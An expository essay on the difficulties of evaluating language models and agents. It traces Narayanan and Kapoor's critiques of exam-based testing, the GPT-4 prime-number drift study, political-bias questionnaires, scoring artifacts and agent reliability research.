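Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the bar exam in later work. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence for Legal Applications*, a 2024 paper with the Princeton computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson, they argued that the legal tasks where AI could change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate. Preparing a court filing has no single right answer, unlike sorting legal requests by area of law, because good lawyers can disagree about strategy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they repeated their criticism of the bar exam and argued that even when a model can do a task, organizations take a long time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected the economic effects to arrive over decades.

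Tests designed for AI often have validity problems too. In *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review led from Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without an agreed definition of it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Replacing human exams with AI benchmarks therefore does not by itself fix the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described.

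Narayanan and Kapoor's recent work looks much more like the qualitative research they called for in 2023. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), with Narayanan as last author, gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Since the papers' findings were not public, the agents could not have memorized them. An agent is a model that can use a computer and work through a long task unaided. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialized chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

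The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' weak point was research judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

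Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, a multiple-choice exam could hardly have shown that an agent gives up on its best idea after one small experiment.

In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". They noted that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. This is a weak argument, because an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in a census. Their conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4, which sped up law students' work but barely improved its quality. It is now out of date for self-contained tasks, because professionals rated GPT-5.5's output at least as highly as an expert's in 85% of comparisons.

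GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI also lists under professional work, it scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Astra needed an average of 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is still plenty of work that the best models cannot do reliably, but at that rate of improvement "far-fetched" is too strong a word for the idea that they could replace at least some professionals.

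## How much do results depend on the prompt?

In their March 2023 post, Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned an MBA exam question that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had reworded. The new details wouldn't have fooled a person, but ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5, got the question wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to see a more elaborate experiment of this kind. In the comments on AI as Normal Technology, where the post appears, one reader reported that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time in a brief test. Another guessed that OpenAI had added such rewordings to GPT-4's training data.

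A wrong answer to a reworded question is hard to interpret because the model may have memorized the original, or it may be sensitive to wording even on questions it has never seen. Later in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor examined two studies in which the choice of test questions or prompt greatly affected the results, with no sign that memorization was involved.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the first version of their study of changes in GPT-4. The study later included the LeetCode results. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Some news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

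All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were mostly guessing, each tending to give the same answer regardless of the number. The March GPT-4's written reasoning supports this. In one case it listed the possible divisors up to 139, then said that none of them worked, but it hadn't done any division.

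They explained the change by distinguishing a model's capability, what it can do under some prompt, from its behavior, what it does under a given prompt. They argued that chatbots get their capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then regularly adjust its behavior through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Behavior should therefore change between versions while capabilities stay about the same. OpenAI's finding that training on human feedback barely changed GPT-4's average exam score fits this account. But fine-tuning can have unintended effects, and Zou compared it in Scientific American to introducing mutations by gene editing.

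Narayanan and Kapoor thought the distinction would be little comfort to users. A prompt that worked in March could fail in June, and software that relied on it might break. OpenAI kept older versions available for only a few months.

In October 2023, Chen and colleagues revised their paper and added 500 composites of their own. The overall fall was smaller but still large:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
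|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| All 1,000, with no request to think step by step | 59.6% | 51.0% |

The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's because most of these were easier. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those are even or end in 5, and only about 5% have no factor below 30. Their sample of 500 would therefore include only about 27 numbers as hard as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

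Labeling every number that is even or ends in 5 as composite, and all others as prime, would have scored about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This suggests that a score of 84% required very little arithmetic, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule. The March version also missed so many composites that it must have missed at least about a quarter of those with a factor below 30, which it would have caught if it had really divided by every number on its list. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the logic mostly sound apart from arithmetic mistakes.

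A score of 84% is well above the 50% that giving the same answer every time would earn. Asking the March version to think step by step raised its score by 24 points. The June version did not follow the request and usually replied with one word.

The revised paper also includes an arithmetic test that is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1, as in 7, 49, 97, 130, 10, 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in short ranges, such as 7306 to 7311. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, when it answered "one" most of the time. Giving the same answer every time would therefore score roughly a third, so the March version must have done some calculation to reach 83.6%.

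However, the March version got only 27% of these questions right when it wasn't asked to think step by step. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the June version no longer writing out its work, which is a change in behavior. Showing that the June version still had the capability would have required a prompt that restored the March score, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't report one. The evidence was better for LeetCode, where the June version's programs worked once Chen and colleagues removed the formatting marks.

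Chen and colleagues also gave both versions 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to about 82%, a much smaller shift than in the prime-number results, but 12.2% of its individual answers changed.

### ChatGPT's political opinions

In August 2023, newspapers reported that ChatGPT had a liberal bias. The claim came from *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), which found that ChatGPT favored the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the United Kingdom. Motoki and colleagues asked it to agree or disagree, with no neutral option, with the 62 statements of the Political Compass questionnaire, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". They then asked it what an average Democrat and an average Republican would choose. Its own answers were closer to the Democrat's. Because a model's answers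 vary between runs, they repeated the questionnaire 100 times with the statements in random order.

In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT themselves. When they asked directly for its opinion, GPT-4 refused on 52, answered five directly, and on the other five said it had no personal opinions but offered a view anyway. GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, refused on 33 and answered 24 directly. When Narayanan and Kapoor made the models pick a multiple-choice option, both gave direct answers about 80% of the time, up from 8% for GPT-4.

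Motoki and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not run on, and it never refused. Their prompt was also more restrictive than a plain multiple-choice question, because it ruled out explanations and asked for a list separated by vertical bars. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to comply with rigid formats like this because another program usually reads the output.

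Colin Fraser tried the prompt on ChatGPT and found a more serious problem. The prompt named the Democrat before the Republican, and when Fraser swapped them, ChatGPT sided with the Republican more often. It agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time, according to a Fraser post quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. Repeating the questionnaire 100 times with the statements shuffled averages out chance variation, but it could not reveal this problem because the parties were in the same order in every run. Fraser tested ChatGPT rather than text-davinci-003, so the result is better evidence that the method is unreliable than that party order produced the published finding.

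A model that declines to give an opinion isn't necessarily neutral. One reader of the August post objected that a model's discussion of a topic could have the same slant as the opinion it withheld. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly thought that bias in ordinary conversations mattered more than the opinions a model states in a test, but outside researchers couldn't study it properly because they didn't know what people asked chatbots.

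Two years later, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, took up the objection that people don't use chatbots to fill in questionnaires, citing other critics. This time they tested GPT-4 and compared its answers with those of real people in a Pew Research Center survey. When asked to answer as an average American, GPT-4 gave answers that matched those of left-wing Americans more closely than the real average did (regression coefficients of 0.75 and 0.45). That comparison used only 19 questions, and the researchers still told GPT-4 to pick an option without explaining it.

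Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write paragraphs on political themes, which is closer to ordinary use. Its "average" text was more similar to its left-wing text on most themes, but to its right-wing text on others, such as US military supremacy. This is better evidence of a political lean than the 2023 study provides, and shows that the direction of the lean depends on the topic.

Other tests have had this problem too. A Washington Post test made models answer political questions in 30 words or fewer, a limit almost no real user sets, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* OpenAI tested five versions of each question, worded with slants ranging from liberal to conservative. Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* objects that adding a slant changes the question, so the same answer may not be appropriate for every version.

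### The "minefield" talk

Narayanan and Kapoor brought these cases together in *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*, a talk at Princeton on October 4, 2023. They asked whether a test measures "something intrinsic to the model" or an artifact of the prompt. Their political example shows how prompt sensitivity can become a problem of construct validity. A chatbot may have no stable opinion for a questionnaire to measure if it refuses to answer under one wording, favors Democrats under another, and favors Republicans when the order changes.

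Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a chatbot's political bias does not exist independently of the people who use it. If so, researchers can't measure it with a better questionnaire and need to observe real use. They called on AI companies to publish transparency reports and suggested that researchers collect their own data on real-world use.

Narayanan and Kapoor then returned to GPT-4's bar and medical exam results. They said they couldn't be sure whether contamination had affected those results, but that exams designed for people "tell us almost nothing" when applied to language models. This claim is stronger than the argument in their March post, though no stronger than the post's tagline. Their work in between doesn't justify the stronger claim. It showed that a poor choice of questions or prompt can produce a misleading result, but didn't test how a professional exam score changes with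 the prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also narrowed their complaint in the newsletter post introducing the slides. They wrote that they were mainly concerned with questions about the effects of chatbots on society. They considered these concerns somewhat distinct from those of developers choosing between models, whose problems were better understood.

### Scoring rules and newer models

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case when they used GPT-4 in a program that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. GPT-4's share of exact matches rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version often broke the program's required format, so even a correct answer could produce an error message.

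Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation more widely. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions or the answer format but not the question. They scored the answers both with common automatic methods and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the second model judged the answers.

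Model rankings also became more consistent. For the four openly available models on the same benchmark, the average correlation between rankings under different prompt templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. This suggests that a sensible scoring method can make comparisons like OpenAI's exam comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 fairly robust to wording.

A model used as a judge may, like the model it marks, be sensitive to its prompt, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this. To guard against the problem, Hua and colleagues tried a second judge, which gave nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge, and had people mark a sample of answers.

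Human graders gave Gemma-2 the same verdict under all 12 templates on only 52% of the sampled GPQA Diamond questions. On the other 48%, whether its answer was marked right depended on the template. Its total score could still stay nearly constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others. These changes matter little for ranking models, but they matter to a lawyer who asks a question once and relies on the answer. Gemma-2 is a small model, so its instability on hard questions may not generalize to the best current models.

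### The reliability of AI agents

Narayanan and Kapoor have since studied larger models on longer tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested agents running on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents were tested on GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline.

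They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. They measured prompt robustness as the success rate on the rewordings divided by the rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that completed 60% of the original tasks and 54% of the reworded ones would score 0.9. Many models were still sensitive to superficial rewording, although the newest generally did modestly better. Rewording could cause more trouble than a failed tool or a changed data format, which most models handled well.

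Like an average exam score, this measure doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. An agent that failed different tasks under each wording could still score 1, as long as its total didn't fall. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately by running every task five times with the same prompt. If *p* is the share of successful runs, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

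Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. It improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. These results cover only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether the latest models have closed the gap between reliability and accuracy.

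The choice of test matters for agents, as it did for chatbots. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents' rankings can change depending on which tasks are sampled, how difficult they are and which judge scores them.

How much unreliability is acceptable depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. They say it may be useful to a professional who reviews all its work, but would be unacceptable working alone.
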